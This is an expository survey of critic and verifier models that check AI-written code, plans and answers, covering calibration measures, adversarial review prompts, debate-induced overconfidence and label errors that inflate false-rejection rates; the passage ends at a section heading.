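# Critic and verifier models for checking AI plans and outputs

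## What critics and verifiers do, and how they are scored

Language models now write code, plans, proofs and answers faster than people can check them, so developers often have a second model call check the first one's output. The checking model acts as a critic when it describes faults in words and as a verifier when it returns a verdict or a score, and in many systems it does both at once.

For example, a coding agent might receive a bug report for Django, a Python web framework, and submit a patch. Before the patch is merged, a second model call receives the bug report and a copy of the repository with the patch applied. This reviewer can read files, run commands and write its own tests. It has no access to the fix that Django's developers wrote or to the tests that will later score the patch. It returns a pass or fail verdict, written feedback and a list of findings.

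*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this arrangement with three Claude 5.5 models, each at three effort settings, on 90 agent-written patches. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. After stricter tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 were counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Depending on model and effort, the reviewer accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. Some of those acceptances may be defensible, because a model that later classified the bug reports judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed a test of something not requested in the report. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose coding harness uses a review gate of this kind, though the results do little to support using one.

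Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their feedback. Those reviews succeeded as criticism but reached the wrong verdict, at least by the stricter tests, so the feedback and the verdict need separate names.

### The roles

| Role | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A task | A plan, patch, proof or answer |
| Critic | The task and the generator's work | Comments that name faults |
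| Verifier | The task and the generator's work | A verdict, a score or a probability that the work is correct |
| Sound verifier | Work in a formal language, with formal rules | Acceptance or rejection; it never accepts work that breaks the rules |

A good critique makes claims that its reader can test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes Claude Haiku reviewing a faulty function for the greatest common divisor. The critique followed the call gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21), showed that every later call would repeat those arguments, and proposed moving the remainder to the second argument. The repaired function returned 7. Other critics have a tighter format. CriticGPT, the OpenAI model described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer.

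*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function V(x, r) that takes a problem x and a response r and returns 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it. Most current verifiers write out some reasoning before the verdict. A verifier can also return a probability, which is either a number the model writes or the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

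Sound verifiers are ordinary programs. A plan validator steps through a plan and checks that each action's preconditions hold at that point, and a proof checker similarly checks each inference in a proof. They guarantee only that the work satisfies their rules. If someone has formalised the wrong theorem or left a constraint out of the planning problem, the program will accept work that follows the rules but isn't what the user wanted. A test suite is an even weaker check on what the user wants, because it tries only a few inputs. All 55 of the wrong Django patches had passed the original SWE-bench tests.

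In self-verification, a model checks its own work. Meta-verification checks whether the faults a verifier reports exist and whether they justify its verdict. An adversarial review prompt tells the checking model to look for faults before it judges the work, while a plain prompt asks whether the work is correct.

Model-written criticism of this kind dates from about 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The team also compared the models' ability to recognise a flawed answer with their ability to state the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. They concluded that larger models still had relevant knowledge that they did not put into their critiques.

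### Why checking may be easier than producing

The case for a second call assumes that checking an output takes less skill or work than producing it. This is clearly true for some tasks. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which can take many trials to solve but almost no work to check. The essay also gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose but years to test.

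*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one, a factual gap and a computational gap. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A model that answers "true" or "false" makes one small choice, while a model that writes an answer makes a long series of choices, each of which can go wrong. The computational gap comes from the structure of the problem. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation is much easier than finding them. A reviewer of a database migration plan may have neither advantage, so results on sudoku-like tasks are weak evidence of how well it will perform.

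For code, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), by the engineers behind OpenAI's deployed reviewer, offers a third reason. It argues that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while refuting one usually needs a few targeted guesses and checks. In the paper's tests, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had spent.

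This argument applies only to refutation. One failing input is enough to reject the divisor function above, but to accept it with the same certainty, a checker would have to show that no input fails, which a handful of checks can't do. So a model may be good at finding faults and still have little basis for its approvals.

Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key reduces grading a competition problem to a comparison, and a thorough test suite does much the same for a program. But someone has to write the key or the tests, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) identifies a weakness in this step. A model applying a specification judges something it has been given, whereas a model writing one has to produce it from scratch. If the model leaves an acceptable answer off its list, it will reject that answer every time, and its checks will look orderly despite the error.

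Zhou and colleagues paired 15 models as generators and verifiers and found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so their solutions lack the contradictions that expose weak models' errors.

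The same experiments showed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they can reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections in their hard set. In those cases the model gained nothing from checking, because it was solving the problem instead. These models are now well behind the frontier and the percentages have surely changed, but the mechanism looks less tied to a generation of models. A related pattern appeared in OpenAI's newer reviewer. When Trębacz and colleagues cut its thinking budget, its detection of known bugs fell faster in model-written code than in human-written code. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the model-written code, so this was a case of self-verification.

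### False rejection, false acceptance and the base rate

A critic or verifier makes a false rejection when it judges correct work faulty, and a false acceptance when it judges faulty work correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items it rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items it accepts.

"False positive" means different things in different papers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false positive is a buggy program that the reviewer accepts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on scientific papers, uses the term for nearly the reverse, a complaint that a panel judges clearly false, made about a clean paper.

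The "false-positive rate" there also has a different denominator, the total number of complaints raised. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about machine-learning papers instead of 12. Its total complaints fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. Neither percentage shows how many sound papers drew a false complaint.

The usefulness of a verdict also depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are correct. Shen and colleagues estimate that 83.3% of the Django patches that pass the standard tests are actually correct. In their experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 47% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of correct ones. At those rates, if it reviewed 1,000 patches that had passed the tests, it would accept about 785 correct ones and 79 wrong ones. Of the accepted patches, 90.9% would be correct, compared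 with 83.3% without a reviewer.

The reviewer's rejections would be less reliable. It would reject about 88 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so roughly one rejection in three would be a mistake, even though it rejects only 6% of correct patches. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, about one rejection in ten would be a mistake at the same error rates, but only 66.6% of the accepted patches would be correct.

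Missed bugs and false alarms are not equally harmful. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment by multiplying the chance that it is right by the harm it would prevent, then subtracting both the effort a person spends checking it and the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. They therefore accepted missing some real bugs to keep developers' trust. They tolerate far more false alarms in checks used during training, where no person reads the complaints. When an agent acts on an objection, the critic's errors can affect the finished work. The recovery rate is the share of otherwise failing runs that an intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins.

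### Scoring stated confidence

A reviewer that returns a probability instead of just a verdict lets the user choose the threshold for acceptance. Scoring such a reviewer requires different measures. In these measures, p is the stated probability that a piece of work is correct, and y is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Overconfidence = average p − average y

Overconfidence is the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points. This average can hide large errors, because underconfidence about good work offsets overconfidence about bad work.

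Calibration is a stricter test, requiring that about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success actually succeed. It is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups estimates into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate across the bins, weighted by bin size.

ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average p in the bin|

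A perfect ECE is zero. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence as well.

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is also better. The score falls when estimates are better calibrated and when they separate successes from failures more sharply.

AUROC = (success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher p + half of the tied pairs) / all such pairs

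AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so subtracting 20 points from every estimate does not change the AUROC.

An example shows how these measures differ. Suppose three of ten tasks succeed. Reviewer A gives every task an 80% chance of success, while Reviewer B gives 60% to each of the three successes and 30% to each of the seven failures.

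| Reviewer | p on the 3 successes | p on the 7 failures | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | +50 points | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| A, lowered to 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 30% | +9 points | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |

Reviewer A starts out 50 points overconfident. Lowering every estimate to 30% makes A perfectly calibrated, because three of the ten tasks succeed. But A still can't tell good work from bad, since all 21 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, and any threshold accepts all ten tasks or none. Reviewer B has a poor ECE of 0.33 (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3), because the tasks it rated 60% all succeeded and the tasks it rated 30% all failed. Yet accepting only the tasks it rated above 45% gets every decision right. With a record of past outcomes, B's estimates are also easy to correct by treating 60% as near-certain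 success and 30% as near-certain failure. Relabelling A's estimates can't show which tasks will fail, because A gives every task the same estimate.

A harsher prompt can therefore lower a reviewer's confidence without improving its judgement, or the reverse. When most work fails, as in this example, a reviewer that lowers its confidence in everything will look better calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in coding agents by comparing how much confidence falls on patches that work with how much it falls on patches that fail. An evaluation of any critic has to check whether criticism lowers confidence more where the work is wrong. It also has to measure how much correct work the critic rejects.

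## Asking a model to look for faults, and its effect on overconfidence

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether an adversarial review prompt makes coding agents' confidence more realistic. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. These were leading models when the paper appeared in February 2026, but much stronger ones have since replaced them.

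Separate agents, built on the same model as the coding agent, estimated its probability of success. They could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but couldn't change anything or see the test results. Some gave their estimate before any work began, using only the task description and the repository. Others read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the coding agent's run. The rest reviewed the finished patch in a copy of the repository with the patch applied.

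The plain and adversarial prompts both came at this last point, with the same patch and the same access. The plain prompt asked the model to review the patch and estimate the probability that it was correct. The adversarial prompt told the model that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps. The model was to explore the surrounding code, search for flaws and report them before giving its estimate on the same scale from 0 to 100.

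| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, plain → adversarial | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% → 61% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% → 62% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% → 47% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

With the plain prompt, all three models predicted that most patches would work, but most failed. The adversarial prompt reduced every model's overconfidence, but each model's estimates were still at least 20 points too high. Even these lower estimates predicted outcomes less well than giving each model's actual success rate for every patch, which would have produced better Brier scores than the reviewers' (0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude).

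The share of failing patches that reviewers rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. A team that merged every patch rated that high would still merge nearly half of the failing ones. The adversarial reviewers also averaged 23.4 steps instead of 12.7, which raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The experiment had no plain-prompt reviewers that worked for as long, so the drop could be due to the wording, the extra inspection, or both.

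### Uniform and selective drops in confidence

Most of these patches failed, so ECE could have improved because of a uniform drop in confidence. Each model's ECE fell by 0.12 or 0.13, and its average estimate fell by a similar 12 to 15 points. Subtracting a fixed amount from every plain-prompt estimate would have had much the same effect.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore separated a uniform drop from a selective one:

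1. For each patch, they subtracted the adversarial estimate from the plain estimate, which gives the drop in confidence.
2. They averaged the drops over the patches that passed the tests, and separately over the patches that failed.
3. They compared the two averages. Equal drops mean that the prompt lowered confidence in everything alike. A larger drop on failing patches means that it widened the gap between good and bad work.

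For example, a reviewer might rate every patch at 80% with the plain prompt. If the adversarial prompt lowers its ratings to 75% for working patches and 55% for failing ones, a threshold of 65% would separate the two groups.

| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
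| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The adversarial prompt lowered GPT's ratings of working and failing patches by almost the same amount, and AUROC fell slightly. The results for Gemini and Claude look more promising. On average, Gemini rated failing patches 2 points higher than working ones with the plain prompt, but rated working ones 10 points higher with the adversarial prompt. Claude's gap in favor of working patches grew from 5 points to 12. But Gemini solved only 22 tasks and Claude 27, and changes of this size can easily arise by chance in such small groups. If the prompt affected ratings of working and failing patches equally, a change as large as Claude's would still occur about 9% of the time, and one as large as Gemini's about 18%.

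The pass and fail labels also contain some errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated stronger tests for 64.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. As with the Django patches, some patches that Kaddour and colleagues counted as working were probably faulty, and a reviewer that lost confidence in those was right to do so.

Kaddour and colleagues don't report how many working patches lost a high rating under the adversarial prompt. That number matters to anyone who uses the ratings to decide which patches to accept, because Farrag found that a more demanding prompt can also lead a reviewer to reject more correct code.

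The estimates made during the work show that a good ECE can be misleading. Between the 25% and 75% marks, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%. At the 75% mark their ECEs were 0.21 and 0.19, better than any the adversarial prompt achieved, but their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.53, barely above chance. Claude's confidence fell further on runs that went on to succeed (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). Its low estimates still produced a good ECE because most runs failed.

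### Recalibrating estimates from past outcomes

If a prompt only lowers every estimate, simple arithmetic can do the same job for less money. Platt scaling is a standard way to do it. It takes a record of past estimates and outcomes and fits an S-shaped curve that turns each raw estimate x into a new one:

new estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

The fit chooses a and b so that the new estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If patches rated around 80% have succeeded 35% of the time, the curve will turn 80% into roughly 35%. As long as a is positive, patches with higher raw estimates also get higher new ones, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes this in a study of models that answer questions about medical images. That study improved AUROC on open-ended questions only by adding a separate measure of whether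 the model was hallucinating.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's plain-prompt estimates and got an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. They don't say which tasks they used to fit the curve, but the ECE is so low that they probably fitted and scored it on the same 100 tasks, or on overlapping parts of them. On the tasks used for fitting, Platt scaling makes the average rescaled estimate equal the success rate, so if the rescaled estimates all fall in one bin, the ECE is zero. If they had fitted the curve on 50 tasks and scored it on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would typically have differed by 7 or 8 points by chance, and the ECE would probably have been at least that large.

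So the 0.01 is weak evidence about how well the curve would do on new work. The conclusion about GPT still holds, because it rests on the equal drops and on an AUROC that didn't rise. A fairer comparison would recalibrate both sets of estimates before comparing their Brier scores. Gemini's and Claude's adversarial estimates might well score better on that comparison, but Kaddour and colleagues give a recalibrated figure only for GPT.

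Recalibration is useful to someone who acts on an agent's stated confidence. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey applied Platt scaling to agents' stated confidence on Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by a negligible 0.3 standard errors or so, while a score that rewards accurate probabilities throughout a run changed by about 43 standard errors. A rule such as "hand over to a person below 40%" depends on accurate probabilities, because a badly scaled estimate triggers it at the wrong times even if the ranking is good.

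Platt scaling, however, needs past outcomes from similar work. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) gives an example using a different recalibration method on a model that detects an irregular heart rhythm. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.087 to 0.059 on ordinary recordings, but the new probabilities became less reliable when the researchers added noise. A software team that switches to a new agent, or gives its current one harder tasks, should expect a similar loss of reliability. An adversarial prompt needs no past outcomes, so it is a reasonable stopgap for a team that has just started.

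### What the reviewers found and missed

One task was to fix OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, so that search results would include a certain identifier. The patch added one line to put the identifier on the list of fields that the program fetches by default. The plain-prompt reviewer found that the line matched the treatment of other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the output, would drop the identifier after it was fetched. It gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

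Another patch that failed was meant to fix an error in an authentication service by adding a missing method. The plain-prompt reviewer called the patch complete and gave it 92%. The adversarial reviewer raised concerns but judged them minor and irrelevant to the main use, and gave it 85%.

The prompt led both reviewers to look for problems, but only one correctly diagnosed what it found. In code review generally, diagnosing a problem seems to be harder than noticing one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on changes with known bugs. The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem there in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in 56.2%. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, identified the bug in 75% of runs. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns and spent most of their effort reading and searching.

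An instruction to be critical can also increase the number of objections without improving their quality. *Adversarial Review* (2026) paired a code reviewer with a critic meant to challenge it. The first version scored 0.457 on F1, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of comments that were right, while three other methods scored around 0.50. In one case, the critic agreed with all of the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative one. In another, the reviewer approved the code, the critic gave in, and a real bug disappeared from the final review. A revised prompt raised the score to 0.533, the best of the group.

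Part of the difficulty comes from asking how confident a model is in a whole patch. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this confidence is unreliable because a single missed edge case makes the whole patch fail. If a patch has to get ten independent things right and has a 95% chance on each, a reviewer that checks them one at a time will find each reassuring, even though the whole patch has only about a 60% chance of being correct.

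Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on how plausible the patch looks. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that web search made agents severely overconfident, which the researchers attribute to noise in the retrieved pages. Code interpreters, which give deterministic feedback, reduced the miscalibration. The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment had read-only access, so the results may understate how much an adversarial prompt can help when the reviewer can run the code to check for suspected faults.

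### Confidence under opposition

An adversarial prompt asks a model to argue against a piece of work on its own, whereas in a debate an opponent makes the counterarguments and the model has to decide how much they should lower its confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models hold 60 policy debates of three rounds each. After every round, each debater privately stated its probability of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%.

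In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between models, the models' average confidence that they would win started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated identical copies of themselves, so uncertainty about the opponent's strength doesn't explain the increase. Even when models debating their copies were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

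Another test used a self red-team prompt, which told debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they would. Average confidence rose from 67.03% to 70.08%, about 3 points instead of 10. The debaters still finished 20 points above 50%, the only average that makes sense, so the prompt slowed the escalation but left most of the overconfidence in place. An average also can't show whether the eventual losers lowered their confidence more than the winners did.

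Asking for reasons to doubt has done little in forecasting either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts, including one with a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that a prediction has failed and explains why. That prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did any other after a correction for the number of prompts tested.

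Unlike a reviewer, a debater has a side to defend, so the debate result applies most directly to a generator answering criticism of its own work. The debaters were also models from 2025 or earlier. Later experiments with different designs have found similar stubbornness. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect. When a model stuck to its answer after criticism, its confidence did not fall. The debates still helped, correcting the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been wrong with more than 90% confidence. Criticism can evidently correct an answer without making the stated confidence more informative.

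*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured this separation in agents that debated whether a source text supports a claim. Their confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. AUROC rose from a very low 0.535 to 0.606. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence (62.9%).

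A critic's confidence can be less informative than that of the model it criticises. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), one agent proposed scores under a marking rubric and another audited them. The first agent's confidence detected serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.634 for the auditor's.

Pressure from a user can also improve the ECE for the wrong reason. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the ECE of a model's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after a user tried to persuade it, even though its stated confidence remained about 30 points below its accuracy. Over the same turn, the ECE of the probability that the model assigned to its answer rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about whether its calibration improved.

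Hearing opposing arguments may help an observer more than it helps the participants. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges who heard a single adviser with judges who heard a debate. With a single adviser, the judges' confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell. In debates between advocates within the same subtopic, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose. This favours leaving the final estimate to a party that has heard the criticism and has no position to defend.

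### Self-critique and training on critiques

Prompts may have only a limited effect on overconfidence because of how models produce confidence statements. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that raise the stated number whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components substantially improved calibration. The later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, may worsen overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which this training damaged calibration. If training causes the problem, further training is a natural way to correct it.

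*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. In the prompting version, a model reread the question and its own reasoning, looked for ambiguities and gaps, and revised its answer and confidence, repeating the process five times. Across four models and six sets of questions, self-critique helped slightly on mathematics but made calibration worse on factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on ComparisonQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about single facts, one round raised the ECE from 0.195 to 0.238. Repetition seemed to amplify each model's existing tendency, so Llama grew steadily less confident and Qwen steadily more confident.

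In the training version, a small model answered about 2,000 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o then compared the small model's reasoning with a reference solution and wrote a critique explaining why the stated confidence was too high, too low or about right. The small model trained on these critiques. A simpler form of training used the same questions but taught the model to state 100% confidence in its correct answers and 0% in its wrong ones.

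On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, critique training cut the ECE of a small DeepSeek reasoning model from 0.261 to 0.176, compared with 0.242 for the simpler training. AUROC also rose with the critiques, from 0.559 to 0.630. The model's accuracy rose by 8.3 points, almost exactly as much as its ECE fell. The two changes were nearly as close for Qwen, whose accuracy rose by 3.9 points while its ECE fell by 4.7. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated when it answers more questions correctly, even if its stated confidence stays the same, so much of the calibration gain may have come from higher accuracy.

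Critique training did nothing useful on ComparisonQA, where there is little reasoning to criticise. On mathematics it lowered the DeepSeek model's ECE from 0.480 to 0.432, and training on StrategyQA alone gave almost the same result (0.434), which suggests that the skill carries over between subjects. But the model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.274 before training and 0.328 after. Both values are below 0.5, which means that the model was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, even after training.

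### Agents that learn to predict failure

An agent can also learn confidence directly from whether its runs succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state, at every step of a task, its probability c that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of the reward for each step was

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

where y is the outcome, as in the Brier score. Honest estimates earn the most under this rule. When the true chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 80% earns 0.54.

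In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text commands, this kind of training cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. Discrimination improved less. Early in an attempt, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent that had only learned to state its confidence in the right format.

The gains looked larger on recorded runs, where AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 across three simulated environments. To check how much of this could come from cruder signals, Hathidara tested predictions based only on the step number and output length. These reached 0.79 to 0.86, and matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara controlled for both signals, the trained estimates still scored 0.63 to 0.81 while the untrained ones were near chance,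 so the agent had learned something beyond step number and length, though less than the uncorrected scores suggest.

The model had mostly learned which tasks were hard. From its first step, it could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling successful attempts at the same task from failing ones. A manager deciding which jobs to give an agent needs the first ability, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept a patch needs the second.

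The SWE-bench Pro results fit this distinction. Estimates made before any work began had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, each slightly higher than the same model's score with the plain prompt after seeing the patch. The margins are too small to establish a difference for any one model. In one task, for the web browser qutebrowser, an agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. The plain-prompt reviewer later gave 82% to a patch that looked sensible but failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer and draws its attention away from what made the task difficult.

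Other researchers predict failure from an agent's behaviour instead of its stated confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* uses features of the entire run, from its overall course to its small-scale stability. Mehta, in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used a simpler signal: whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Across 8,000 runs on questions that require several searches, agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths in ten runs, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. This consistency measure detected failures with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. It requires no training or critic, but the agent has to do the task ten times.

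## Objections to work that is correct

A reviewer that looks harder for faults may also object more often to work that has none. Jin and Chen found that models asked to explain their verdicts and propose fixes were much more likely to reject correct programs, and rejected most of those they reviewed. Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 and found a much smaller effect, partly because many of the "correct" programs contained bugs.

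### The original experiment

Jin and Chen took more than 700 small programming problems from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each problem, so they could measure false rejection and false acceptance on the same written requirements. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged one program at a time without running it. The three prompts asked for different outputs:

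- a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code meets the requirement
- the verdict, followed by a short explanation
- the verdict and then, if it is no, an explanation and a corrected program

GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval was 26.2% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 58.5% when it also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when it asked for an explanation and a fix. On MBPP, the longer prompts prevented at most 19 of GPT-4o's false acceptances but added more than 250 false rejections. Other models were less affected. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. Farrag calculates that, across all five models and three benchmarks, false rejection averaged 41.9% with the shortest prompt and 60.7% with the longest, while false acceptance fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

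All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so a written explanation can't have caused a rejection. But the model reads the whole prompt before it answers, and two of the three steps in the longest prompt apply only if the answer is no. Jin and Chen called the problem "over-correction" in an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). They argued that requiring a model to justify its answer and patch the code biases it towards assuming a defect. They proposed two prompts without the fix step. One has the model list the requirement's obligations and check the code against each. The other has it summarise the requirement, then separately summarise what the code does.

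### Bugs in the "correct" programs

Farrag reused the programs and prompts with six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and checked whether the labels were right.

Each released MBPP test defines a function containing three assertions but never calls it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, every buggy program failed, but so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries. The 533 entries also cover only 91 requirements, and eight defective reference programs account for 46 entries, so the original scoring can penalise a reviewer several times for spotting the same bug.

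Farrag first excluded programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests. Counterexamples then exposed defects in 79 of the remaining programs labeled correct, including many Java translations with faults such as integer overflow. The reviewers had often been right to reject these programs. One round of checks confirmed 39 new defects, and in 29 of those cases a reviewer had rejected the program and named the defect.

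| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected with counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Label errors can't explain the gap between the two studies on the original labels, because Farrag used the same scoring there. The newer models are probably better reviewers, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. The further fall from 20.3% to 5.9% comes largely from better labels, although the audited set also added Java programs.

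The effect of the prompt remains after all these corrections, but it is small. In every row of the table, the explain-and-fix prompt produced 1.4 to 1.6 times as many false rejections as the verdict-only prompt. With corrected labels, the increase was 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2). Stronger models may be less sensitive to the prompt. On the audited labels, the false rejection rate rose by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

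The corrected rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected, so undiscovered bugs in accepted programs still count as correct acceptances. The rates also depend on what counts as correct. They rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if a program that fails only at a numeric limit is good enough for the user.

Label errors can also inflate false rejection outside code. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted a false claim in the source passages for each of 300 questions and had models answer from the altered passages. Other model calls then acted as judges, checking the answers against the original passages. If a judge objected to an answer that had avoided the planted claim, the objection looked like a false alarm. But a person examined 25 of these objections and found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had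 found a different, real error that the label didn't cover, such as an accounting rule attributed to the wrong regulator. With only 25 cases, the share of these objections that are actually false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

### What the longer prompt adds

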